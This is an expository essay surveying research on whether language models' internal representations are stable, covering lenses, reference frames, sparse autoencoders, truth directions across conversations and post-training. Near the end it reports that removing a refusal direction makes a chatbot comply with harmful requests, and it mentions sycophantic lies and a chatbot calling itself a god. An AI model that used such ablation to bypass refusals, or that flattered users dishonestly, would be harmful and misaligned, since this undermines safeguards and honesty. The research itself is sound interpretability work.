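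Universality is the view that all sufficiently capable learners end up with the same concepts. Its critics' more basic objection is that every model in these comparisons learned from records that people made, mostly of things at a human scale. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. The models could converge on patterns in these records, which would look the same as converging on reality. Adding satellite images and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them, using their own theories to decide what was worth measuring.

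The critics also point to physics, where Newton's and Einstein's theories both use the word "mass" and give almost the same numbers at everyday speeds, but the concept behaves differently in each. Two learners could likewise agree on everything in ordinary photographs and text and still divide the world into different concepts elsewhere. If the best descriptions at different scales don't combine into one, more data might produce a patchwork of concepts instead of a single shared set. A mathematical theory of "natural latents" describes conditions under which different learners would find the same summaries, but the critics also dispute whether the world generally meets those conditions.

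Defenders can accept that people filter the record without accepting that people invented its contents. A photographer chooses to photograph a salmon but doesn't decide that it looks more like a trout than like a truck. Huh and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They calculated how often colours occur together in small photographs, using the pixels and no captions, and the resulting arrangement of colours roughly matched both human perception and the arrangement that models learn from text. Shared wording can't explain that match, though similar choices about what to photograph and what to write about might explain some of it.

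I find the critics persuasive about learners with different senses or without human data, because no experiment here includes any.

The objection is weaker against the claim that relations among concepts stay stable under retraining. A new version of a language model learns from much the same human record as the old one, so its concepts can keep their relations whether those relations come from the world or from the record.

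Agreement between models also doesn't establish what their shared states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies an old puzzle, the disjunction problem, to the Platonic hypothesis. A state that becomes active for horses and, on dark nights, for some cows might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. As with the edge-detecting cells, correlation alone can't show which is true. Finding the same state in a second model doesn't help, because that model may respond to the same cows. The paper suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data, and calls for tests of what representations do in a task.

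Model stitching is a step towards such tests. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map and check whether the combination still works. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi did this with two vision models trained on different collections of photographs, and the combined network still performed well. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the method to networks that predict how a scene will change, whose predictions a program can use to plan actions. For several pairs of good models, planning worked about as well after stitching, although differences in architecture limited this compatibility. When stitching works, the later layers of one network can use what the early layers of the other represent, which is closer to sharing a meaning than just having the same neighbours.

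## Reading meaning from layer to layer inside one model

Training adjusts the layers of a single network jointly, so they work together without any stitching. But an outside observer can't tell from this what the vectors passing between them mean.

A transformer ties vectors to tokens in only two tables, the embedding and the unembedding. Between them, the residual stream of a 32-layer model takes 31 intermediate values at every position, and the model has no table linking those values to tokens. The prediction loss doesn't force the middle layers to use either table's coordinates. In principle, one layer could rotate the stream and a later one could undo the rotation without changing the predictions. The architecture makes such wholesale changes less likely, because each layer only adds to the stream, so earlier contributions remain unless a later layer cancels them.

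### Lenses and what they assume

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the unembedding to a middle-layer vector as if it were the final one. If h is the vector after some layer, the model's eventual scores are

scores = unembedding applied to normalise( h + everything the remaining layers add )

where "normalise" is a rescaling step just before the output. The logit lens drops everything the remaining layers add. On GPT-2 this works fairly well, and the guesses converge on the final prediction with depth.

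*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens works much less well on other open models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over a large sample of text, its probabilities differed from the model's own by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the smallest and largest Pythia models that the paper compared.

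One cause is that the updates from the remaining layers don't average to zero. Another is what Belrose and colleagues call representational drift, a change in how the numbers in a vector vary together. This change is gradual from layer to layer but often sharp at the last one.

Their tuned lens corrects for both. For each layer, it fits a matrix A and a constant vector b, then applies the logit lens to Ah + b. The fit brings the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, which makes the tuned lens far more accurate and less biased than the logit lens alone. Since the lens is trained on the model's output, it could in principle use information that the model doesn't. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by removing the directions that most influenced the lens's predictions, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's predictions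 too.

The tuned lens also provides some evidence of stability. A map fitted for one layer of Pythia-12B usually works on nearby layers with only a small increase in loss, so the coordinates change gradually. On Vicuna, a chatbot made by training LLaMA further, a lens fitted to LLaMA-13B worked nearly as well as one fitted to Vicuna itself.

A third method, the Jacobian lens, came from Wes Gurnee and colleagues in 2026.

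| Lens | How it treats a middle-layer vector | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | Applies the unembedding directly | The layer already uses the output's coordinates |
| Tuned lens | Applies a fitted map, then the unembedding | One map per layer suits every context |
| Jacobian lens | Applies the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the final vector | The effect is similar in every context |

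### Fixed anchors

Fitting a new map for each layer creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to follow a meaning through the network. If the reading changes between layers 10 and 11, either the state changed or the ruler did. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *SemRF*, propose holding the ruler fixed. (The name is short for Semantic Reference Frame.)

The analyst picks a set of anchors, such as the vectors of a dozen candidate next words, and a rule that turns any state into one number per anchor. The anchors and the rule stay the same at every layer. Each state belongs to the anchor with the highest number, and the gap between the two highest numbers shows how secure that assignment is. The analyst can then trace a prediction as it moves from "trout" to "salmon", and measure how much later layers undo the progress of earlier ones.

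An anchor needs one vector for building a state and a matching one for measuring it. For example, if the building vectors are (1, 0) for "salmon" and (1, 1) for "trout", a state made of one unit of salmon is (1, 0). Taking dot products with the same two vectors gives 1 for salmon and 1 for trout, even though the state contains no trout. Measuring with (1, −1) and (0, 1) instead gives the correct values, 1 and 0. These measuring vectors form the pseudo-inverse of the building vectors, a generalisation of the ordinary inverse to matrices that aren't square.

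In a language model, the embedding supplies the building vectors and the unembedding supplies the measuring vectors. If the transposed embedding is the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding, the anchors taken from the two ends of the model coincide. Neither ordinary training nor sharing one table between the embedding and unembedding guarantees this condition.

Gu and colleagues therefore require only an approximate fit for the chosen anchors. If the columns of E are the building vectors and the columns of U the measuring vectors, the condition is

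‖UᵀE − I‖ ≤ ε

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for perfect measurement. A second condition is that almost all of the state, at every layer analysed, lies in the space that the anchors span. If c holds the true amounts of the anchors in a state and r is the part of the state outside that space, then

measurement error ≤ ε‖c‖ + ‖U‖‖r‖

When both terms are small, a change in the measurements reflects a change in the state, and two frames built on the same anchors agree closely. If each frame has ε = 0.05, distances between states in the anchors' space measured in one frame are within about 11% of those measured in the other.

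*SemRF* contains proofs but no experiments, so it is unknown how often real models meet these conditions. The second condition looks hard to meet, since a dozen anchors span only a dozen of a model's thousands of dimensions, and a state halfway through the network contains much more than a choice among a dozen words.

Even where the conditions hold, the analyst chooses the frame. Fixed anchors make states comparable across layers, but this doesn't show that the later layers use those anchors for anything. Similarly, a coastguard can compare a ship's position from day to day by recording its distances from three church towers, but the records don't show that the captain steers by the towers. Gu and colleagues describe the method's scope as "local and diagnostic".

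### The frame that the remaining layers supply

Four months later, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, derived the measuring directions from the model instead. What a middle-layer state means for the next word depends on what the remaining layers do with it. If one changes the state very slightly and lets the rest of the network run, the score of "fish" changes slightly too. The direction in which a small change raises that score fastest is the lexical readout of "fish" at that state:

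b(v) = Jᵀ( w(v) − w̄ )

Here w(v) is the unembedding's vector for token v, and w̄ is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, so the formula measures a token's score relative to the average. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each number in the final normalised vector changes per unit change in each number of the state. Multiplying by its transpose pulls the unembedding's vector back through the remaining layers. The readouts of all the tokens together make up the state's native frame.

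This frame changes with the context because the remaining layers attend to earlier words. For example, an invented model might have two numbers per state and one layer left, ignoring w̄ and the normalisation. The unembedding's vector for "wings" is (0, 1), so its score is the second number after the last layer. That layer adds c times the first number to the second, and attention sets c to 1 if the text has mentioned a cave and to −1 if it has mentioned baseball. After the word "bat", the readout of "wings" is therefore (1, 1) in cave texts and (−1, 1) in baseball texts. These directions are at right angles, and the best single direction for both, (0, 1), has a cosine of only 0.71 with each.

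Every lens that uses one map per layer has this kind of limit, because it gives each token only one direction. Let κ be the average cosine between a token's readouts in different texts. No fixed direction can have an average cosine above √κ with those readouts. If the readouts and a direction r all have length 1, the average cosine of r with the readouts is the dot product of r with their mean. This can't exceed the length of the mean, and over many texts the square of that length approaches κ. In the invented model with equally many cave and baseball texts, half of all pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have a cosine of 0, so κ is 0.5 and the limit is 0.71.

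Gu and colleagues measured the limit in two open models. Halfway through the layers, it was 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 in OLMo3-7B, so the readouts of the same token in two different texts had an average cosine of only about 0.09 and 0.12, respectively. No lens can exceed this limit, however well it is fitted, because the limit is a property of the model. But the limit applies only to directions, so a lens fitted to the model's output, such as the tuned lens, could still give probabilities close to the final ones. Gu and colleagues didn't test the tuned lens.

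#### Holding back part of the computation

The complete native frame is of little use as a lens because running all the remaining layers in full gives the model's final output, whichever layer the run starts from. Gu and colleagues therefore leave out some of the attention. LexFrame[0] runs the state through the remaining layers but replaces what they would gather from other positions with an estimate of what attention typically adds. LexFrame[1] lets the state attend to earlier positions but stops those positions from exchanging information with one another.

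Halfway through both models, LexFrame[1]'s directions had an average cosine of 0.97 with the native readouts. (Over all layers the average was 0.89 in SmolLM3 and 0.87 in OLMo3, because the method is weakest in the early ones.) Its predictions were also much closer to the model's own. The table gives averages over layers, with the KL divergence in natural-log units:

| Method | Divergence, SmolLM3 | Divergence, OLMo3 | Same top token, SmolLM3 | Same top token, OLMo3 |
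| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | 29.06 | 5.66 | 4% | 15% |
| Jacobian lens | 7.51 | 6.19 | 14% | 13% |
| LexFrame[0] | 0.87 | 0.93 | 64% | 64% |
| LexFrame[1] | 0.16 | 0.15 | 86% | 86% |

In one example, OLMo3 continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian". Gu and colleagues list three methods' readings after every fourth layer. LexFrame[1] gives "Guardian" from layer 16 on, the Jacobian lens from layer 20 and the logit lens from layer 24.

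LexFrame[1] runs most of the model's remaining computation, so its reading at layer 16 shows what the later layers would compute from the state. It does not establish that the word is already present there. This also makes its close agreement with the output less surprising than it seems when compared with lenses. The agreement isn't automatic, however, since the method picks the model's top token only about 40% of the time when it starts from the embedding.

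#### Evidence for and against a stable frame

These results are strong evidence against one kind of stability. In the middle layers of these two models, no fixed direction measures support for "fish" in every text. Training also moves the readouts in the middle layers away from those at the end. The two were much closer in early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), and the logit lens's divergence from OLMo3's output rose from 2.32 to 5.66 as training went on.

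The directions vary with context, but the rule that maps a context to its directions stays fixed, so this variation isn't drift. The same parameters and the same text always give the same readout. In the invented model, "bat" makes "wings" more likely after a mention of a cave and less likely after a mention of baseball, as it should.

Some of the output's coordinates also work earlier in the network. For each token, Gu and colleagues took the final vector whose scores come closest to picking out that token alone, and pushed middle-layer states a short way along it. Averaged over layers, the intended token's score rose more than any other's in 80% of cases in OLMo3 and 45% in SmolLM3. When they instead used the native frame to compute a new direction for each state, the figures were 100% and 98%. A fixed direction can thus work fairly well for writing a token into the stream, even at layers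 where fixed directions work poorly for reading one.

The bound also applies only to directions that affect the next token's score, so a direction for "is factual" or "is in English" could stay the same in every context without violating it.

In another experiment, they replaced the state at one position with a real state from another position at the same layer and measured how much the output changed. The change correlated only weakly with the cosine distance between the two states (rank correlation 0.27 in SmolLM3 and 0.28 in OLMo3), but strongly with the difference between the states' LexFrame[1] readings (0.94 and 0.95). This is a reason for caution when comparing models, because much of the evidence that separately trained models converge rests on plain similarities between vectors. Two models could agree on those similarities while using their states differently.

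### Dictionaries of concepts

Lenses describe a state only in terms of tokens, and many concepts have no token of their own. Concepts also rarely correspond to single numbers in a vector. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in its vectors by giving the concepts directions that aren't quite perpendicular.

Superposition works if few concepts are active at once. For example, a plane can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that ignores negative values gets the right answer. If the first two are both active with strength 1, they interfere, and the dot product with each of their directions is only 0.5.

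A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It learns what *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes as an overcomplete dictionary, one with more entries than the vectors have numbers. It approximates each vector h from the language model as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, every d is a learned direction, and nearly all of the strengths z are zero. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation. To keep most strengths at zero, a ReLU autoencoder adds a penalty on their total, while a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and give it a label, such as "adverbs of frequency".

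If a dictionary listed the concepts that a model really uses, it would be close to a written version of the model's semantic frame, and the list should be the same every time.

#### Changing the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training dictionaries on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if the vector that detects it and the direction it adds each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vector of the same counterpart.

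Different runs on one layer of Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 entries, shared 42% of their entries. Runs on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, shared only 30%. After nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's entries still occurred in no other run.

Many of the unmatched entries made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well when it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. A single dictionary therefore misses concepts that another run would have found.

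#### Changing the size

The size of a dictionary also affects what it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The larger dictionary had 657 entries with no close match in the smaller one, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary usually improved its approximations, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

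Larger dictionaries fill gaps, but they also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time, and training rewards having fewer active entries. To look for merged entries in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E. These parts resembled entries from smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic concepts, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

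#### A more favourable measurement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied to this kind of scepticism in *Position*, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries of 16,384 entries on Pythia-160M. This figure is the average cosine between matched entries, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of entries that match. The 0.80 also comes from a smaller dictionary at a different place in the model, so the two figures aren't comparable. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

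Matched entries that were active more often had more similar directions. The average cosine was 0.51 for entries active less than about twice per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequently active. Entries with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. Another language model rated the similarity of matched entries' descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines.

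### Is the dictionary unstable, or the model?

The language model was identical in every run of these seed experiments, so changes in the model can't explain why the dictionaries differed. The share of entries that reappear also depends on the kind of dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. With one setting of the ReLU type on the same layer, the shares were 81% and 0.3%, although those dictionaries approximated the vectors less accurately. (Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable, whereas Song and colleagues ranked TopK higher.)

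| Source | Dictionaries compared | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 entries | Entries with a close counterpart in a second run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 entries | Entries with a close counterpart in a second run | 30% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 1,536 and 768 entries | Entries of the larger with a close match in the smaller | 57% |
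| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 entries | Average cosine of matched entries | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 entries | Entries that reappear in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |

Gerasimov and colleagues deleted entries from the approximations, fed the results back into GPT-2 and measured the loss. Deleting unstable entries, the ones that failed to reappear, raised the loss much less than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable entries to compensate for their lower activity. Unstable entries were also more often about spelling. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable entries.

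Unstable entries from different runs nevertheless occupied much the same region of the space. Suppose a model represents hue as a position in a plane. One dictionary might have entries for the red and blue directions in that plane, while another has entries for orange and green. Few entries would match, but both pairs would span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable entry in a real model.

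They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed, so the stability in the trained model comes from training. Automatic descriptions could still score well on the random model, so a plausible label is weak evidence that an entry corresponds to anything the model uses.

The same contrast between tool and model appears in networks that solve physics equations. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched dictionary directions from different seeds. But a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable, even when the researchers retrained the physics networks themselves.

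The disagreement among dictionaries is still evidence about language models. Song and colleagues show that if a model's vectors were sparse sums of directions from one fixed list, and a TopK dictionary had the right size, enough varied data and a perfect fit, every run would find the same list, apart from order and scale. Real dictionaries still disagree, so at least one of these conditions fails. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of entries remained unstable even after ten billion tokens of training. The true list may be far longer than any dictionary so far. Or some concepts may occupy planes and larger regions instead of single directions. Then there would be no unique list to find, even if the model represented those concepts the same way every time.

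## How meanings shift within a conversation and under further training

Some shifts with context, like those of the readouts in a transformer's middle layers, help a model interpret words correctly. If it read "bank" the same way beside "river" and beside "loan", it would misread one of them. But a model would lose the meaning of "bank" if, halfway through a conversation about mortgages, it began to describe the lender as the side of a river.

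Some of what a model represents as true shouldn't change with the conversation. For example, sound can't travel through a vacuum, whatever a user and a chatbot have discussed, so a model that represents this as true at the start should still do so at the end.

### A factuality direction in conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, an open chatbot from Google, and followed it through several conversations. They used two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have the same answer in any context. Topic questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), concern the subject of one conversation. The factual answer was "yes" as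 often as "no", so a direction that only tracked the word "yes" would fail.

The researchers gave the model each question with "Yes" already filled in as its answer, and again with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer. This let them see how the model represents even answers that it would never give. They then fitted a logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates two groups of vectors, to 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. If φ is an answer's score along this direction, the margin for a set of questions is

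margin = sum over questions of [ φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer) ]

If "No" scores 3 for the vacuum question and "Yes" scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. With the scores swapped, it subtracts 5. A negative margin means that, overall, the direction scores wrong answers higher than right ones.

In the first test, a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted assistant plays along, claiming that all Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After these three exchanges, the margin for the held-out science questions was negative. A direction fitted to ethical questions also flipped. Qwen3 14B, a Chinese open model, showed the same pattern.

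The explanation is fairly mundane. In ordinary conversation, the factual answer is also the answer a chatbot is supposed to give, so the regression could have found a direction for either. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training examples, labelled them according to the real facts, and refitted the regression. They wanted a direction that would rank the answers correctly whether or not it was opposite day.

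They tested the new direction on two longer conversations, which they replayed to Gemma as if it had written the chatbot's side. One was a published conversation between a person and another model about the model's consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed positive in both conversations, while the margin for topic questions became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

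| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | – | 0% |

(The figures are the share of answers that match the researchers' labels. The labels for consciousness are open to dispute, but those for chakras are much less so.)

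The flip also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The flip was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and barely visible in the 4-billion one. Openly fictional stories had much less effect. One about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the representations, and one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them only a little more.

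#### Belief, role or mislabelled direction

The model's answers and representations changed together, but the change was very easy to reverse, so the conversation may not have changed what the model believes. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations flipped each time the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the chatbot criticised its earlier replies moved the margin a good part of the way back.

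Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe this as role-play, in which the model's representations adapt to the character it is playing. This fits the argument between two copies and explains why a replayed script works as well as a real conversation and why stories have less effect. But an actor who plays a god still knows that she isn't one. Likewise, if the direction tracked truth, it should have kept tracking what is true outside the role, so role-play alone doesn't explain why it flipped.

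A third possibility is that the direction means "what the current speaker holds to be true" rather than "true". The refit ruled out "the answer expected here", but this reading fits all the examples used in the fitting, since someone playing opposite day still thinks that the Sun is larger than the Earth and merely says otherwise. It also fits the later results, because a character who believes in chakras can still know that sound needs air, and the author of a science-fiction story doesn't claim that it happened. No experiment has confirmed this reading. If it is right, the direction kept its meaning throughout and only the speaker changed, much as the word "I" follows a fixed rule but refers to whoever is talking.

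One result is harder to explain this way. The researchers fitted another direction just before the answer, and pushing the model's state along it made "yes" more likely. The push still worked roughly as intended after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. So a direction's effect on the output can reverse within one conversation. This was a different direction from the one in the main experiment, though, whose causal role the researchers couldn't test because they measured it after the answer.

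### Truth directions across topics and phrasings

If a direction fitted to simple facts tracks something other than truth, it should also fail on other topics and wordings. Most studies measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a direction that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10, the directions separated true from false versions of these statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC near 0 on statements with "not". They may have tracked whether the city and country belong together, which would make "Paris is not in France" look true. Directions from the middle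 layers worked for both kinds of statement, so someone who looked only at layer 7 would have mistaken a simpler property for truth.

Truth directions failed more often on harder statements. One direction was fitted to statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. When the list had five cities, its AUROC was only 0.57. A direction fitted to the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first direction didn't capture. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, similarly found that truth directions carried over well to logical variations on a statement and less well to trivia and exam questions.

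The best direction also depends on wording. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, it became nearly perpendicular to the one fitted without the question. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about tasks in their title, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*.

A right angle between two directions is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Suppose a model's vectors vary a lot in their first number (variance 1) and hardly at all in their second (variance 0.01). The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, yet they rank statements in nearly the same order, because the second number hardly affects the scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

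weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √( aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb )

Here a and b are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the test vectors. In the example, the weighted cosine is 0.83. Across pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a direction fitted to one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two directions' scores on the test data. But it does mean that a direction's failure on new data is better evidence of separate directions than a right angle between the two directions is.

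Ying and colleagues found that directions fitted to any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. But the directions did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, where a chatbot drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did equally badly when a user had told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the violation.

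A direction fitted to all the datasets together worked on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that the model has a general truth direction alongside narrower ones. But the fitted direction could also be a sum of narrower ones. Suppose true statements about science have the vector (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), while true statements about the user's opinions have (0, 1) and false ones (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1, even though the model in this example has no common representation of truth. In the steering experiments, pushing along narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general one made it slightly worse. This is consistent with a sum, but the model could also compute a general direction and rarely use it.

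#### The same fact in unusual words

A direction can fail on new wording even if the model represents the statement well, because the direction was fitted to too narrow a range of wording. To avoid this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, fitted new classifiers for each kind of altered wording. They added typos, put statements into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the altered statements were for each model by their perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token.

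Every classifier became worse at separating true statements from false ones as the wording became more unusual, in all four model families tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on a set of simple statements was at least 0.96 with the original wording and declined steadily as perplexity rose. It also declined on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

This is a real limit on stability, since the facts were the same in each version. But part of the decline may come from the model misunderstanding garbled or badly translated sentences, and a person would also misjudge some statements full of typos. The experiment doesn't separate these misunderstandings from failures to retain the fact after understanding the sentence.

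### New relations from a list of words

A context can also give familiar words new relations. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They recorded the words along a random walk between neighbours and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list, but not the grid.

They measured the match between the grid and the model's vectors by adding up the squared distances between neighbours:

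energy = sum over neighbouring words of ‖h₁ − h₂‖²

For example, if "apple", "sand" and "math" are neighbours in that order and the model places them at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If it places "sand" at 2 and "math" at 1, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. As the list grew longer, the energy fell and a plot of the 16 vectors came to look like the grid. Shortly after the energy reached its lowest point, the model became much better at predicting a valid next step. In a version with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26, as the list required.

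The old relations sometimes persisted. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, the usual order still dominated the two main axes of variation. The new order appeared on the next two, and with enough context the model followed it accurately. Similarly, a person playing a game with shuffled weekdays doesn't forget that Tuesday follows Monday.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler account. In a random walk, each word is next to the previous one on the grid, so a model can make valid predictions by copying earlier pairs of words with its induction heads. Disabling these heads made the model much worse at the task. The map in the vectors might then be a by-product. For instance, if attention adds some of the previous word's vector to the current one, neighbours will end up closer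 together without the model using their arrangement.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same words, and found both shapes in the model's vectors, in perpendicular sets of dimensions. They argue that copying alone would produce a single blend of the two. They also took the model's final state after a walk on one graph and inserted it into a run on the other. At late layers, this almost completely transferred the first graph's predictions, including links missing from the second run. This transfer is weaker evidence against copying than they suggest, because the inserted state came from a 1,400-word run, which would normally include every link in such a small graph.

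#### Structure that the model can't use

On a conceptual-role view, a word gains a new meaning only if the model uses the word's new relations in inference. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models continued a walk on the graph well when it was part of their own unfinished reply. They did much worse when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the prediction. Their vectors still matched the graph equally well in both cases.

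In a harder test, the models read a walk and then several examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down", which they had to apply to a new word using the layout. The best scores were around 40%, on the small grid. When the researchers gave each word's coordinates explicitly, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' vectors also matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than during the walk.

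Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words formed a line but failed almost completely on grids. The two Gemini models tested with an explicit layout solved nearly every problem. In the open models, the words gained new neighbours in the vector space, though their role changed little. These results don't cover newer models, but they show that a rearrangement of vectors can be a poor guide to what a word means to a model.

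### Further training of the same model

Changes in meaning within a conversation end with it because they don't alter the model's parameters. Further training does alter the parameters, and could change what any direction does in every later conversation. But it starts from the existing network, so it should be less likely than retraining from scratch to rearrange the coordinates.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. In each version they computed a truth direction from the average vectors of true and false statements, and a refusal direction from those of harmful and harmless requests. They then tried the earlier model's directions in the chatbot:

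| Test on the chatbot | With its own direction | With the earlier model's direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly sorts true and false statements about cities | 95% | 96% |
| Refuses harmful requests after removal of the refusal direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Refuses harmless requests after addition of the refusal direction (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

The truth direction barely changed. Across six sets of statements, the earlier model's direction performed within four percentage points of the chatbot's own, and it changed the chatbot's true/false answers about equally well. The refusal direction didn't carry over. This makes sense, because the additional training taught the model when to refuse, whereas it had already learned facts such as which country Paris is in. The change may have been gradual, since adding the earlier refusal direction to a version trained only on sample dialogues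 still made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

Du and colleagues also copied states for individual facts between the two versions. States from the earlier model almost always worked in the chatbot, but the chatbot's states often failed in the earlier model. Further training had apparently added new ways to represent facts while leaving the old ones usable. Tools for interpreting models also carry over, as the tuned lens did from LLaMA to Vicuna. In 2024 Connor Kissane and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model could usually reconstruct the vectors of its chatbot version.

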